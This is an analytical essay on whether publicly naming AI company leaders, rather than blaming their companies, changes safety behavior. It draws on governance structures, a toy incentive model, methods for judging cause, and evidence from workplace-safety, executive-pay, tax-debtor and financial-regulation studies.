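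Anthropic divided control between its founders and an outside body when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the two special shares behind this arrangement. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which it uses to elect its four directors. Neither share entitles its holder to profits. Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they cannot outvote the founders when the founders agree.

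The trust can also remove those four directors, who make up a majority of the board. Since a board normally hires and fires the chief executive, the trust can, on paper, bring about Amodei's dismissal. Amodei does not control the founders' share alone either. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

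The trust's power has depended on filling its board seats. In early October 2026, before the listing, one of its four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). The three directors chosen by the trust could at best tie with the other three, and the chief executive had the right to break ties. The agreement that governs the trust is not public. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped choose the first trustees.

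Zuckerberg and Musk are much more secure. Large technology companies often have two classes of shares, and those held by founders and insiders carry ten or even twenty votes each. Fortune (2026) noted in February that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, both use this arrangement, and that critics think it makes founders less accountable. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes through such shares, so the other shareholders cannot vote him out.

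Musk's AI company, xAI, now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, which filed publicly in May 2026 to sell its shares. He then held 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing, gives Class B shareholders ten votes per share and the right to elect a majority of the board. Wang and Binnie of Reuters reported in April that only a vote of the Class B holders could remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Since he would control those shares, he could not be removed without his consent.

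| Leader | Who could remove the leader | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | The board, whose members the nonprofit foundation appoints | Staff and investors reversed the last attempt |
| Amodei, Anthropic | The board, most of whose members the trust appoints | The trust has to fill its seats and be willing to act |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Google's management | He may not have made the decision that critics object to |
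| Zuckerberg, Meta | In practice, only Zuckerberg | He controls most of the votes |
| Musk, xAI | In practice, only Musk | He controls the Class B shares |

Under these arrangements, two of the premises conflict. Musk and Zuckerberg have the clearest power to reverse a lapse because nobody in their companies can overrule them, but a campaign cannot credibly threaten their jobs. Hassabis has a superior who could replace him, and for the same reason he may not be able to reverse a lapse on his own. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic are in between. A leader at any of these companies may still mind losing the respect of colleagues or the goodwill of legislators. However, critics who hope for a resignation should check the company's voting rules first.

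### Weighing the cost against the gain

Whether a leader changes course depends on the size of the pressures on each side. The following toy model is illustrative. Its numbers are invented, and its units could stand for money, reputation or anything else the leader cares about. A leader changes course if

sC + r > b + d

where

- C is what the criticism costs the company
- s is the share of that cost the leader feels
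- r is the personal cost of being named
- b is what the leader gains by carrying on
- d is the cost of seeming to give in.

Suppose that carrying on does 40 units of harm to a company, and its leader feels a tenth of that harm but gains 10 units of benefit. If critics name nobody, the leader carries on, because the gain of 10 exceeds the harm of 4. If critics then name the leader and this adds 7 units of personal harm, the total harm rises to 11 and the leader gives way. But if retreating would also do the leader 3 units of harm by making them look weak, carrying on is the better choice again, because retreating would mean losing the gain of 10 and suffering the further 3.

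| Situation | sC + r | b + d | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics blame only the company | 4 | 10 | Carries on |
| Critics also name the leader | 11 | 10 | Changes course |
| Retreat would look like giving in | 11 | 13 | Carries on |
| Naming the leader halves the criticism of the company | 9 | 10 | Carries on |

The last row describes a campaign that defeats itself. Reporters have limited space, and if they write about the leader's personality instead of the company's conduct, C might fall from 40 to 20. The leader then feels only 2 of the company's 20. With r at 7, the total is 9, which is too little even though d is zero.

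With C at 40 and s at 0.1, naming the leader changes the outcome only if b + d is at least 4 and less than 11. Below 4, criticism of the company is enough to make the leader give way. At 11 or above, adding a personal cost of 7 is still not enough. A late safety report could easily fall within the range, since publishing it is a small burden for the company. Delaying an important product by six months would probably fall above it.

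In financial terms, s is roughly the leader's stake in the company, so it differs greatly from one leader to another. In May, Fortune (2026) reported objections from a group of investment officials, who calculated that Musk would have 79 percent control of SpaceX while owning 42 percent of its equity. With s at 0.42, a company cost of 40 would cost him 16.8, more than enough to change his decision in the first row of the table even if no one named him. But xAI is only one part of SpaceX, so a scandal about its models may cost the whole company very little.

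Anthropic's co-founders are at the other extreme. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4 percent of the company by Lichtenberg's figures, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If they cared only about money, they would hardly feel a loss to the company. But people who founded a company to make AI safer presumably care about its reputation for non-financial reasons too, so their true s is likely higher and can't be calculated from their shareholdings.

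A personal cost gives a leader a reason to change course only if changing course would reduce it, and the model leaves out this condition. Suppose critics accuse Altman of releasing a particular AI model without a report. He can resolve most of the complaint by publishing the report. If they call him a habitual liar, he will bear much the same cost whatever he does. The inequality should therefore include only the part of r that he can avoid. An attack on a leader's character may hurt him more than a complaint about one decision but do less to change that decision.

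Naming may also raise d. After general criticism, a company can correct an omission and describe the correction as routine. A leader accused by name may feel that the same correction would amount to a confession or encourage further demands. Critics can lower d by asking for something specific and letting the leader present it as a voluntary improvement, although the critics then get less credit for the change.

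The strongest reason to doubt the third premise is that nobody can observe r or d from outside, so a supporter of personal criticism can say that r was large if a leader gives way and that d was larger if the leader refuses. The model helps show what a campaign would need to achieve, but it cannot show that any campaign achieved it.

### After attention fades

A leader who changes course under pressure can change back when the pressure stops. Suppose that a few months later critics have moved on, r has fallen to zero, and the company would lose only 10 by going back to the old practice. The leader would lose 1 and gain 10, so a rational leader would go back unless something else prevented it.

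Some changes only have to be made once and are then hard to reverse. After a company publishes a report, readers have copies of it, and a company that has released its former employees from a contract cannot easily bind them again. A promise to test every future model for longer is much easier to break, because the company has to keep it at each release, often when a competitor is about to launch something similar.

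Frequent releases do help critics in one respect, because each new model lets them check again whether the report came out on time and renew the pressure with little effort. They can't do this for lapses that outsiders don't see, such as a shortened test or an internal warning that nobody followed up.

A rule that somebody else can enforce lasts longer than a leader's change of heart. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, for example, the safety committee's authority to halt a release does not depend on Altman's feelings about his critics. A campaign against a leader could help bring about such a rule. It could also make one less likely if the company replaces the leader, the public accepts that as the remedy, and the successor inherits the same incentives.

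Founder control reduces this risk at some companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders can give away 98 percent of their shares and keep their say over the controlling vote. That vote ends only after the number of co-founders in their holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. Critics who win a promise from one of them may be dealing with the same person years later. They can quote the promise back, though they will have little power to enforce it.

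## How to tell whether a campaign changed behavior

Suppose critics name a chief executive over a missing safety report, and the company publishes the report a week later. Before crediting the critics, an observer has to decide how much the company's behavior changed and whether it would have changed anyway.

### A scale of responses

The scale below runs from no response to a lasting change. The examples are for a company that released a model without the system card it had promised.

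| Level | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silence or denial | The company ignores the complaint or insists that no card was due |
| 1 | Apology or statement | The chief executive says the company should have published a card |
| 2 | Changed written policy | The safety framework now requires a card on the day of release |
| 3 | Changed practice that outsiders can check | The company publishes the missing card, or its next model comes out with one |
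| 4 | Change that survives the next commercial test | A card comes out on time even though a competitor's launch has made the company hurry |

A company can skip levels. If it publishes the missing card, it is at level 3 even if it hasn't responded to its critics, apologized, or adopted a new policy.

Political scientists have used a similar scale for governments accused of abusing human rights. Risse and Ropp, in *Introduction and overview*, describe five phases: repression, denial, tactical concessions, formal acceptance of the rules, and behavior that consistently follows them. A tactical concession is a minor step, such as freeing a few prisoners, that a government takes to quiet its critics. Risse and Ropp treat denial as an advance on silence, because a government that argues with its critics has begun to engage with them. The scale here groups silence and denial together because neither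 addresses the lapse.

Risse and Ropp also distinguish commitment from compliance, for companies as well as states. A company commits when it declares that it accepts a rule as binding, and complies when its behavior conforms to the rule over time, which is roughly the difference between level 2 and level 4. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. They found that firms facing identical pressures differed in how and why their practice departed from their policy. When a firm left its response to local units, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. An observer who finds a new policy but an old practice therefore can't assume that the company meant to deceive anyone, though the company still stays at level 2.

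Companies also respond to criticism with good works unrelated to the complaint. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, counted press releases about activities such as disaster relief and support for the arts in the six months before and after a boycott began. The average rose from 3.30 to 4.31 for boycotted firms, but by only 0.17 for large firms picked at random for comparison. The increase was not significantly related to whether a firm met the boycotters' demands. An AI company that announces a grant for medical research after a safety lapse is still at level 0 if it does nothing about the lapse.

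### Resignations and new safety posts

A resignation is hard to place on the scale because it changes who is in charge and may change nothing else. If the critics demanded only that the leader resign, their demand has been fully met, but the company could still release its next model without a system card. The successor might also fix the problem within a month. It is better to record the resignation separately and score what the company does afterwards.

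New safety posts and committees are also hard to interpret as evidence of changed behavior. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) followed 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009. Firms that faced more boycotts and shareholder proposals were more likely to set up a board committee on social responsibility or start publishing reports on it. McDonnell and her colleagues regard both steps as defensive. But firms that took these steps became more receptive to later shareholder proposals, perhaps because directors on such a committee can expect some of the blame for the next scandal.

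One of their examples is Nike, which for years answered complaints about sweatshops by pointing out that it didn't own the factories. It adopted a code of conduct for them in 1999 and audited them more than 600 times over the next five years. In 2001 it set up a board committee with four independent directors. The code belongs at level 2, and the audits reach level 3 only if outsiders could check the results. The committee doesn't clearly fit any level. An observer could reasonably have called it cosmetic in 2001 and part of a real change a few years later.

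An AI company's appointment of a new head of safety counts as at most a change in written policy until observers know whether that person can stop a release and whether they have ever done so.

### Tests of cause

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If the company decided on the change before critics named its leader, the naming didn't cause it. A change soon after the naming is only weak evidence that the naming caused it, because critics often join in when a story is at its height and the company is already about to respond. Observers also need to set a deadline in advance, or critics could claim credit for any improvement in the following years. The deadline should depend on the kind of change, since a company can issue a statement in a day but can't show that it has changed how it releases models until it releases another one.

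A close match between demand and response is better evidence. If critics ask for two more weeks of outside testing and the company adds exactly two weeks, coincidence is unlikely. A vague promise to take safety more seriously could be a response to anyone. McDonnell and colleagues used this test to see whether companies had done what shareholders asked. They found 194 shareholder proposals asking for a social responsibility report or more detail in an existing one. Companies published their first report in the year after such a proposal in only three cases. Many more firms in the sample began publishing reports over those years, so a campaigner looking only at the trend could easily have taken too much credit.

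The most direct test of whether criticizing an executive worked is whether criticizing the company had already failed, with the same demand and enough time for the company to act. Even then, the leader may be giving way to the earlier pressure, because critics usually turn to the leader last, after months of bad publicity for the company. If critics blamed the company and its leader on the same day, nobody can separate the two effects by looking at dates.

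The company may also have faced pressure from regulators, lawsuits, staff, customers and competitors to make the same change. If a company that used to publish its system cards late began publishing them on time in January 2026, when California's law took effect, the threat of a fine explains the change at least as well as any criticism of its chief executive.

The company may also have planned the change already. The Seoul signatories' safety frameworks, for example, were due by the French summit of February 2025, so a critic who named an executive that January and saw a framework appear a month later would have had little reason to credit the campaign. Such plans are often private, so finding no sign of one is only weak evidence that none existed.

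### Tracing one case from the inside

Researchers who study single events call this kind of detective work process tracing. They set out the sequence of events, work out what each possible explanation implies, and look for evidence that fits one explanation better than the others. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, a standard text on the method, sorts the evidence into four tests. Applied to a claim that naming a leader caused a change, they look like this:

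| Test | Example of evidence | If the evidence is there | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The change came within a week of the naming | The claim is a little more plausible | The claim is a little less plausible |
| Hoop | The company made the decision after the naming | The claim is still possible | The claim is false |
| Smoking gun | In a private message, the leader orders the change because of the personal criticism | The claim is very probably true | The claim is somewhat weaker |
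| Doubly decisive | Full records show that the naming changed the leader's mind and that nothing else did | The claim is true and its rivals are false | The claim is false |

Collier illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse vanishes at night and the stable dog does not bark. The dog's silence suggests that it knew the visitor, which points to the horse's trainer, but this is only straw-in-the-wind evidence. Several pieces of such evidence can together make a good case, especially if hoop tests have eliminated the other suspects.

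Collier says that a single piece of evidence rarely settles the matter in social science, and BetterEvaluation, which publishes guidance for people who assess programs, says the same of program evaluation. For AI companies, smoking guns are mostly in private messages, which outsiders see only after a leak or a lawsuit. A leader's public explanation is weaker evidence than a private one, because an executive may prefer to say that he listened to his critics than to admit that his lawyers insisted.

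In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that competing explanations do not always exclude each other. For example, naming a chief executive might embarrass the company's researchers, who then threaten to leave, and their threat might persuade the chief executive to change course. The critics and the staff would then both have caused the change, so an observer would not have to choose between the two explanations.

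### Comparing similar cases

The alternative is to compare two cases that are alike in every important way except that critics named the leader in one and only the company in the other. If only the first company changed, naming the leader looks like the reason. In AI, the closest pair is probably the exit agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic gave departing staff.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the logic of this comparison in 1843. Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* explains why it rarely works outside a laboratory: it requires an effect with only one possible cause, a cause that produces the effect every time, and no error in measuring either. No two AI companies come near that standard, because they differ in who controls the votes, how much their staff care about safety and how many reporters follow them. Seawright, writing about political science methods, notes that scholars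 once respected such comparisons enough to call them "the comparative method" but now think much less of them. Collier still sees great value in matched cases, but thinks researchers urgently need to add evidence from inside each one.

### Why counting cases proves little

Adding up the successes instead can be misleading. For example, eight hypothetical campaigns might have the following results, where success means the company reached at least level 3.

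| | Changed | Did not change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics named the leader | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Critics blamed only the company | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Ronald Fisher's exact test, designed for small tables like this one, can show how easily chance could produce a gap as large as 100 percent against 25 percent. Its starting assumption is that naming leaders makes no difference, so the same five companies would have changed whichever target the critics chose. Chance then determines only how many of those five are in the group whose leaders were named.

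There are 56 ways to choose five companies out of eight. The number of these that include exactly *k* of the four named companies is the number of ways to choose those *k*, multiplied by the number of ways to choose the other 5 − *k* from the four unnamed companies.

| Successes among named leaders | Successes among the rest | Number of ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.071 |
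| 3 | 2 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 0.429 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0.071 |

The two-sided p-value is the total probability of all results, in either direction, that are no more probable than the one observed. Those are the first and last rows here, so p = (4 + 4) / 56 = 1/7, or about 0.14. If naming made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if p is below 0.05.

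The result also depends on how the observer classifies a single case. If the company in the one company-directed success had already planned its change, the count becomes four to none and p falls to about 0.03. If a lawsuit explains one of the four executive-directed successes, the count becomes three to one and p rises to about 0.49. With four cases on each side, only a four-to-none split gives a p-value below 0.05, so a higher value doesn't show that naming has no effect. Twice as many cases in the same proportions as the original, eight out of eight against two out of eight, would give a p-value of about 0.007.

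Even that figure would mean little unless the cases were independent. Four letters to Altman about the same lapse, for example, are closer to one case than to four.

Critics of naming can also miscount if they look only at how often it fails. Sekhon describes a dispute over Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign threats help to cause social revolutions. Barbara Geddes tested it on Latin America, found that only one of eight serious defeats in war led to a revolution, and concluded that her evidence went against the theory. Sekhon calculated that, on a cautious count, revolutions occurred in about one in 18 twenty-year periods without a recent defeat, which is less than half the rate after a defeat. Likewise, naming could work better than blaming the company even if most named executives ignored their critics. Boycotts usually fail too, with 22.4 percent of the 210 in McDonnell and colleagues'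 data ending in a concession.

### Biases in the record

Studying more campaigns would not by itself correct for how critics decide when to name a leader. They tend to do so when they have strong evidence against that person, such as a signature or a leaked message. That evidence would also have made criticism of the company more effective, so a simple comparison overstates the effect of naming. The comparison can also understate the effect if critics name a leader only because the company has refused everything else, since those cases are the hardest to win.

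A second bias arises if reporters cover successful campaigns more often than failed ones. In an invented example, ten of 40 campaigns succeed, and reporters cover eight of the successes but only six of the 30 failures. News stories would then show eight successes in 14 campaigns, a success rate of 57 percent, when the true rate is 25 percent. McDonnell and King acknowledge a similar gap in their data, which leave out boycotts too obscure for the national newspapers. Uneven coverage would also distort the comparison between naming executives and naming companies if the gap is wider for one of them. That seems likely, because a famous executive backing down is a better story than a company quietly correcting a document.

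A third problem is that a company's fame can be hard to separate from the strength of the evidence against it. Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) describes research by the sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child on 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear firms in the 1990s. Critics could credibly have accused nearly all of them of benefiting from sweatshops, but they singled out a small subset. A large firm with a prominent brand and a good reputation was almost certain to be among them. Bartley told Stanford Social Innovation Review that he also suspected the firms most devoted to branding squeezed their suppliers harder than others did. If so, the famous firms were also somewhat guiltier.

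Altman is as well known as a famous brand, so a count based on headlines would include some campaigns aimed at OpenAI among those against him. OpenAI also attracts more lawsuits, staff protests and official attention than an obscure developer. Cases that mostly involve Altman might therefore be weak evidence about naming executives in general.

### A study that would do better

The best way to remove these biases is to choose the target at random. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) randomly divided 24,620 industrial plants in China into groups. When a plant in one group broke its emissions limit, volunteers complained publicly on social media and tagged the local regulator. For other groups they complained privately to the regulator or the firm, and for a control group they did nothing. Automatic monitors recorded emissions every hour, so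 the researchers did not have to rely on the firms' own reports. Over eight months, public complaints cut violations by more than 60 percent compared with the control group, and private ones by about 25 percent.

That experiment doesn't show that naming executives works, because the volunteers complained about firms, and the public complaints also put pressure on officials. But researchers could adapt its design by listing lapses at many AI developers and pairing similar ones. For each pair, they would toss a coin to decide which company received a public letter holding only the company responsible and which received one holding the chief executive responsible. Both letters would contain the same evidence, demand and deadline. The researchers would register the plan beforehand and publish every result. People who hadn't seen the letters would score the responses on the scale.

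To be fair to the executives, the letters could make claims only about the responsibilities of their office, because random selection doesn't justify accusing someone of dishonesty. The study therefore wouldn't measure the effects of attacks on a leader's character, which may be quite different.

The greater difficulty is that there are too few cases. Suppose a quarter of the letters addressed to companies succeeded, roughly the rate for boycotts, and naming the leader doubled that rate. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 58 letters of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The handful of companies that build the most advanced models don't have 116 separate lapses to write about, so most of the letters would have to go to smaller developers, whose leaders may be easier to embarrass or may not care. The companies also watch one another, so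 a letter to one chief executive could change what another does. Buntaine and colleagues checked for such effects by treating 95 percent of plants in some cities and 70 percent in others, which is possible with thousands of plants but not with five AI companies.

An easier improvement would be for campaigners to list each demand, its target and its deadline in a public register before they began. This would leave a record of the failed campaigns that nobody now writes about, though it wouldn't make the choice of target random.

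## Studies of public blame in other industries

Economists have measured what happened after governments, newspapers and investors publicly blamed companies or people for unsafe workplaces, unpaid taxes and excessive pay. In some of these studies, who got the publicity was random or nearly random, which makes its effects much easier to judge than those of a single campaign. The best evidence concerns companies, while there is less on named individuals and some of that is self-reported.

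### Unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than one percent of workplaces in a year. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

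*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, but much more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay below it, and penalties did not bunch just under it. Johnson then looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers of the penalized one.

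The regional offices did not always follow the rule. According to Johnson's online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*, a penalty above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Neighboring workplaces had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection if the penalty was above the cutoff. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced neighbors' violations by about 1.7 per inspection (0.40 / 0.24), a fall of 73 percent from the average of 2.3 among neighbors of workplaces below the cutoff.

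| Workplaces in the same sector | Fewer violations per inspection after a press release | Average without one |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 2.3 |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 2.2 |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 2.2 |

These estimates are imprecise. The standard error on the 5-kilometer estimate is 0.64, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 violations to more than the entire average. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* put the figure at 40 or more, leaving out uninspected workplaces and those more than 5 kilometers away. But the main result held up under several checks. Johnson found no effect at false cutoffs, or at $40,000 before 2009 in regions that had not yet adopted that cutoff. Serious accidents fell too. In the draft,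 neighborhoods where a penalty had crossed the cutoff had 47 percent fewer inspections prompted by a death or multiple hospitalizations.

The evidence is much weaker for the workplaces OSHA named than for their neighbors. Later inspections of workplaces with penalties above the cutoff found 1.40 fewer violations, against an average of 2.54. But many of those inspections followed a complaint, a tip or an accident, and publicity could change which workplaces attract them. Excluding these inspections, the appendix shows a reduction of 0.64 violations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Johnson had only 254 inspections for this comparison and calls the result for named workplaces suggestive. He says they might respond less than their neighbors because an employer that has already lost its reputation for safety, and has few chances to show that it has improved, gains little by improving.

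If the same holds for AI, the main effect of criticizing OpenAI over a missing system card could be that Google publishes its next one on time. Anyone who judged the campaign only by OpenAI's response would miss that effect.

Nearby employers seem to have worried about pressure from their own workers. A press release led to 1.77 fewer violations at workplaces within 10 kilometers where unions were relatively strong, but the estimated effect was almost exactly zero where unions were weak. The likely reason, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), is that bad publicity gives workers more leverage and unions help them use it. This evidence is weaker than the comparison at the cutoff because union strength was not random, and places with strong unions differ in other ways as well.

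Johnson also tested whether employers were simply learning which rules OSHA cared about that year. If so, they should have mainly fixed the kinds of violation described in the press release. Those violations fell by 0.22 per inspection, but all other violations fell by the same amount.

### Russian companies in the foreign press

OSHA is a government agency with the power to fine, but *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008) studied a private critic, the investment fund Hermitage. The fund, run by Bill Browder, lobbied journalists from 1999 to 2002 about corporate governance violations at Russian companies, such as issuing new shares in a way that left outside investors with a smaller part of the company.

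Dyck and his colleagues found that lobbying by the Hermitage fund increased coverage in the British and American press, and that this coverage made a company more likely to reverse the violation. Reporters may, however, prefer stories about abuses that a company is about to correct anyway, or that are bad enough to provoke the authorities without press coverage. To address this, the researchers used the shares that the fund already owned at the start of the period. Hermitage had a reason to publicize abuses at companies in its portfolio, so those companies got more coverage for reasons unconnected with how a particular dispute was likely to end. The effect remained when the researchers used only the variation in coverage that came from these holdings. This result would be wrong if the fund had picked companies that were already more willing to back down.

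The fund seems to have succeeded partly by damaging the companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing regulators to act. Outside investors in Russia at the time had little hope of outvoting whoever controlled a company. The study is therefore some evidence that publicity can change a company even when other shareholders can't outvote its owners, if the owners still need foreign money or someone in government can overrule them.

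### Chief executives and their pay

Reporters have criticized chief executives by name over their pay for decades, and companies have to disclose that pay, so the effects of the criticism are unusually easy to check. *The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation* (Core, Guay and Larcker, 2008) draws on more than 11,000 articles about the pay of chief executives of American companies from 1994 to 2002. A computer program marked an article as negative if words such as "lavish", "exorbitant" or "overpaid" appeared near the executive's name or title. The paper also estimates what each executive would normally earn, given the company's size, industry and performance, and counts anything above that as excess pay.

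Core and his colleagues found no effect of negative coverage on pay in 8,791 observations, once they allowed for the tendency of unusually high pay to fall the next year whether or not anyone complains. They also found no effect on whether the executive left the job, in 10,431 observations. Before they allowed for that tendency, criticism seemed to work, because excess pay rose less, or fell more, for executives who had received more negative coverage. Suppose an executive who normally earns $3 million gets $8 million in one year because of a large grant of stock. Reporters criticize the pay, it returns to $3 million, and the criticism appears to have lowered it. An earlier study of 186 chief executives, by Johnson, Porter and Shackell (a different Johnson), reported that criticism held pay down, but Core and his colleagues think the same natural fall explains its result.

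The researchers offer three explanations for the lack of response. Companies that overpay their leaders may be badly governed and so may ignore outsiders. Boards may also have dismissed the criticism because some of it was unfair. Sanford Weill of Citigroup was the subject of 178 articles on his pay in one year, 40 percent of them negative, although he had earned less than the researchers' model predicted. Greg Reyes of Brocade Communications received about $370 million, more excess pay than anyone else that year, and no negative coverage. Finally, companies that feared bad publicity may already have kept pay down. If so, the threat of being named worked, but a study of people who were named could not detect it.

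Camelia Kuhnen and Alexandra Niessen reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Public Opinion and Executive Compensation* (2012), which covers 1992 to 2008. After the press became more hostile to executive pay, companies gave their chief executives fewer stock options, the kind of pay that reporters criticized most. Kellogg Insight's *How Public Outrage Affects CEO Pay* reports that the response was stronger when the chief executive was younger or the board was more independent. Presumably, younger executives have more of their careers left to protect and independent boards have more power to act.

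The two studies' findings differ less than their conclusions suggest. Kuhnen and Niessen also found that total pay did not fall, because companies made up for the lost options, which the public disliked, with salary, bonuses and restricted stock. Executives' pay also came to depend less on how well the company's shares performed, which critics of excessive pay had not wanted.

The studies also differ in what they measured, which matters more for anyone deciding whether to name an executive. Core and his colleagues measured articles about a particular executive and found no response. Kuhnen and Niessen found a response, but they measured how hostile the press was to executive pay in general, which is closer to a test of criticizing a whole industry.

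Both studies are about executive pay rather than safety. Pay is hard for critics to change because the executive they name personally receives the benefit (b in the toy inequality), and that benefit is large. Altman would lose nothing comparable by publishing a system card, so the pay studies may underestimate what naming him could achieve.

### Tax debtors

The cleanest experiment on naming individuals involved tax debtors. Almost half of American states publish lists of people who owe taxes, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, and the city of Bangalore in India has sent drummers to debtors' homes and offices. Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano sent letters to 34,334 tax debtors in Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin, who together owed about half a billion dollars and were all already on a public list. The researchers randomly varied the letters so that some debtors had more reason to think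 their neighbors would find out.

*Shaming Tax Delinquents* (2018) found that extra public exposure made people more likely to pay if they owed less than $2,500, but had no significant effect on people who owed more. A reminder of the financial penalties for paying late worked for both small and large debts. Shame therefore seems to have been enough when the debt was small. That fits the toy model, in which naming a leader changes the outcome only if giving way requires a fairly small sacrifice.

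Being named can matter less than expecting to be named. Nadja Dwenger and Lukas Treber studied a 2012 Slovenian law that allowed the government to publish the names of self-employed people and companies with overdue taxes. Debtors reduced what they owed before the first list appeared, and publication reduced it only a little further. Johnson's workplaces fit this pattern too, with the clearest improvements at places that OSHA had not yet embarrassed. Critics of an AI executive may likewise achieve more by warning that they will name the executive than by doing it, but only if people believe the warning.

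Evidence from tax debtors is an imperfect guide to how chief executives would respond, because in one respect naming is better suited to debtors. A debtor knows exactly what the complaint is and can get off the list by paying, which a chief executive accused of recklessness can't do.

### Votes against directors

Shareholders can also hold named people responsible through "just vote no" campaigns, in which investors ask others to withhold their votes from one or more of a company's directors. Under the rules most American companies once used, a director without a rival candidate needed only one vote to win, so these campaigns had little chance of removing anyone directly.

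In *Do Boards Pay Attention When Institutional Investor Activists "Just Vote No"?* (2008), Diane Del Guercio, Laura Seery and Tracie Woidtke examined more than 100 such campaigns between 1990 and 2003. They found that the companies' operating performance improved afterwards and that boards forced out more chief executives than expected from the companies' records. Jie Cai, Jacqueline Garner and Ralph Walkling studied ordinary director elections in *Electing Directors* (2009). Even directors of badly performing companies typically got more than 90 percent of the vote. But when support was lower, companies were more likely to replace the chief executive, and they paid chief executives a smaller premium over the normal rate for the job. The votes had little effect on directors' reputations or company performance.

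These findings are based on measurements, but nobody chose the targets at random. Investors start campaigns at companies already in trouble, where the board may be about to change course. Core and his colleagues raise the same problem about research on the boards that *Business Week* listed as the worst in America. Those boards were more likely to replace their chief executives and add outside directors, but the list drew on the opinions of large investors, whose displeasure might have produced the changes without any publicity.

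Even taken at face value, the studies support naming that works indirectly. Shareholders vote against directors, who then put pressure on the chief executive. The campaigners also own shares in the company and can threaten to sell them, a threat that campaigners against an AI company usually can't make.

### Personal accountability backed by law

Unlike critics, regulators can impose duties and penalties on a leader. In October 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced an order against Drizly, an online marketplace for alcohol, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. The FTC alleged that weak security had exposed the personal information of about 2.5 million customers, two years after an earlier incident had alerted the company to the problem. It also alleged that Rellas had failed to put a senior executive in charge of security.

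The order required Drizly to delete data it did not need and to set up a security program. Under the order, Rellas must also make sure that any other business collecting information on more than 25,000 people has a security program if he becomes its majority owner, its chief executive, or a senior officer responsible for security. Commissioner Christine Wilson supported the case against the company but objected to naming Rellas, because she thought the agency was substituting its own judgment for a chief executive's about which problems deserved his attention.

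Drizly's owner, Uber, closed the business in 2024. An order against the company alone would have had no business left to govern, while the part addressed to Rellas still applies wherever he goes next. That is an advantage in an industry where founders often leave to start new companies. But nobody appears to have measured whether the order improved security at Drizly or frightened other chief executives into improving theirs.

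Britain has tried personal accountability on a much larger scale. Since 2016 the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required banks, and later most other financial firms, to give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This comes close to Thompson's proposal to assign named people in advance, and it removes much of the problem of many hands.

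Most of the evidence that the regime works is self-reported. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the banks, surveyed firms and found that about 95 percent said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behavior. The firms were answering their own supervisor, so they had an obvious reason to say that its rules were working and that they took them seriously. The evaluation also had no comparison group, and banks were adjusting to several other reforms after the financial crisis. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, had found that many firms struggled to explain what misconduct would look like in their own business.

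The regulators have imposed few penalties on individuals under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague he had recruited. They also required the bank to report to them annually on how it handled whistleblowers. Staley kept his job until 2021. After a failed computer migration at TSB locked customers out of their accounts in 2018, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca about £82,000. He had been TSB's chief information officer, and few customers could have named him.

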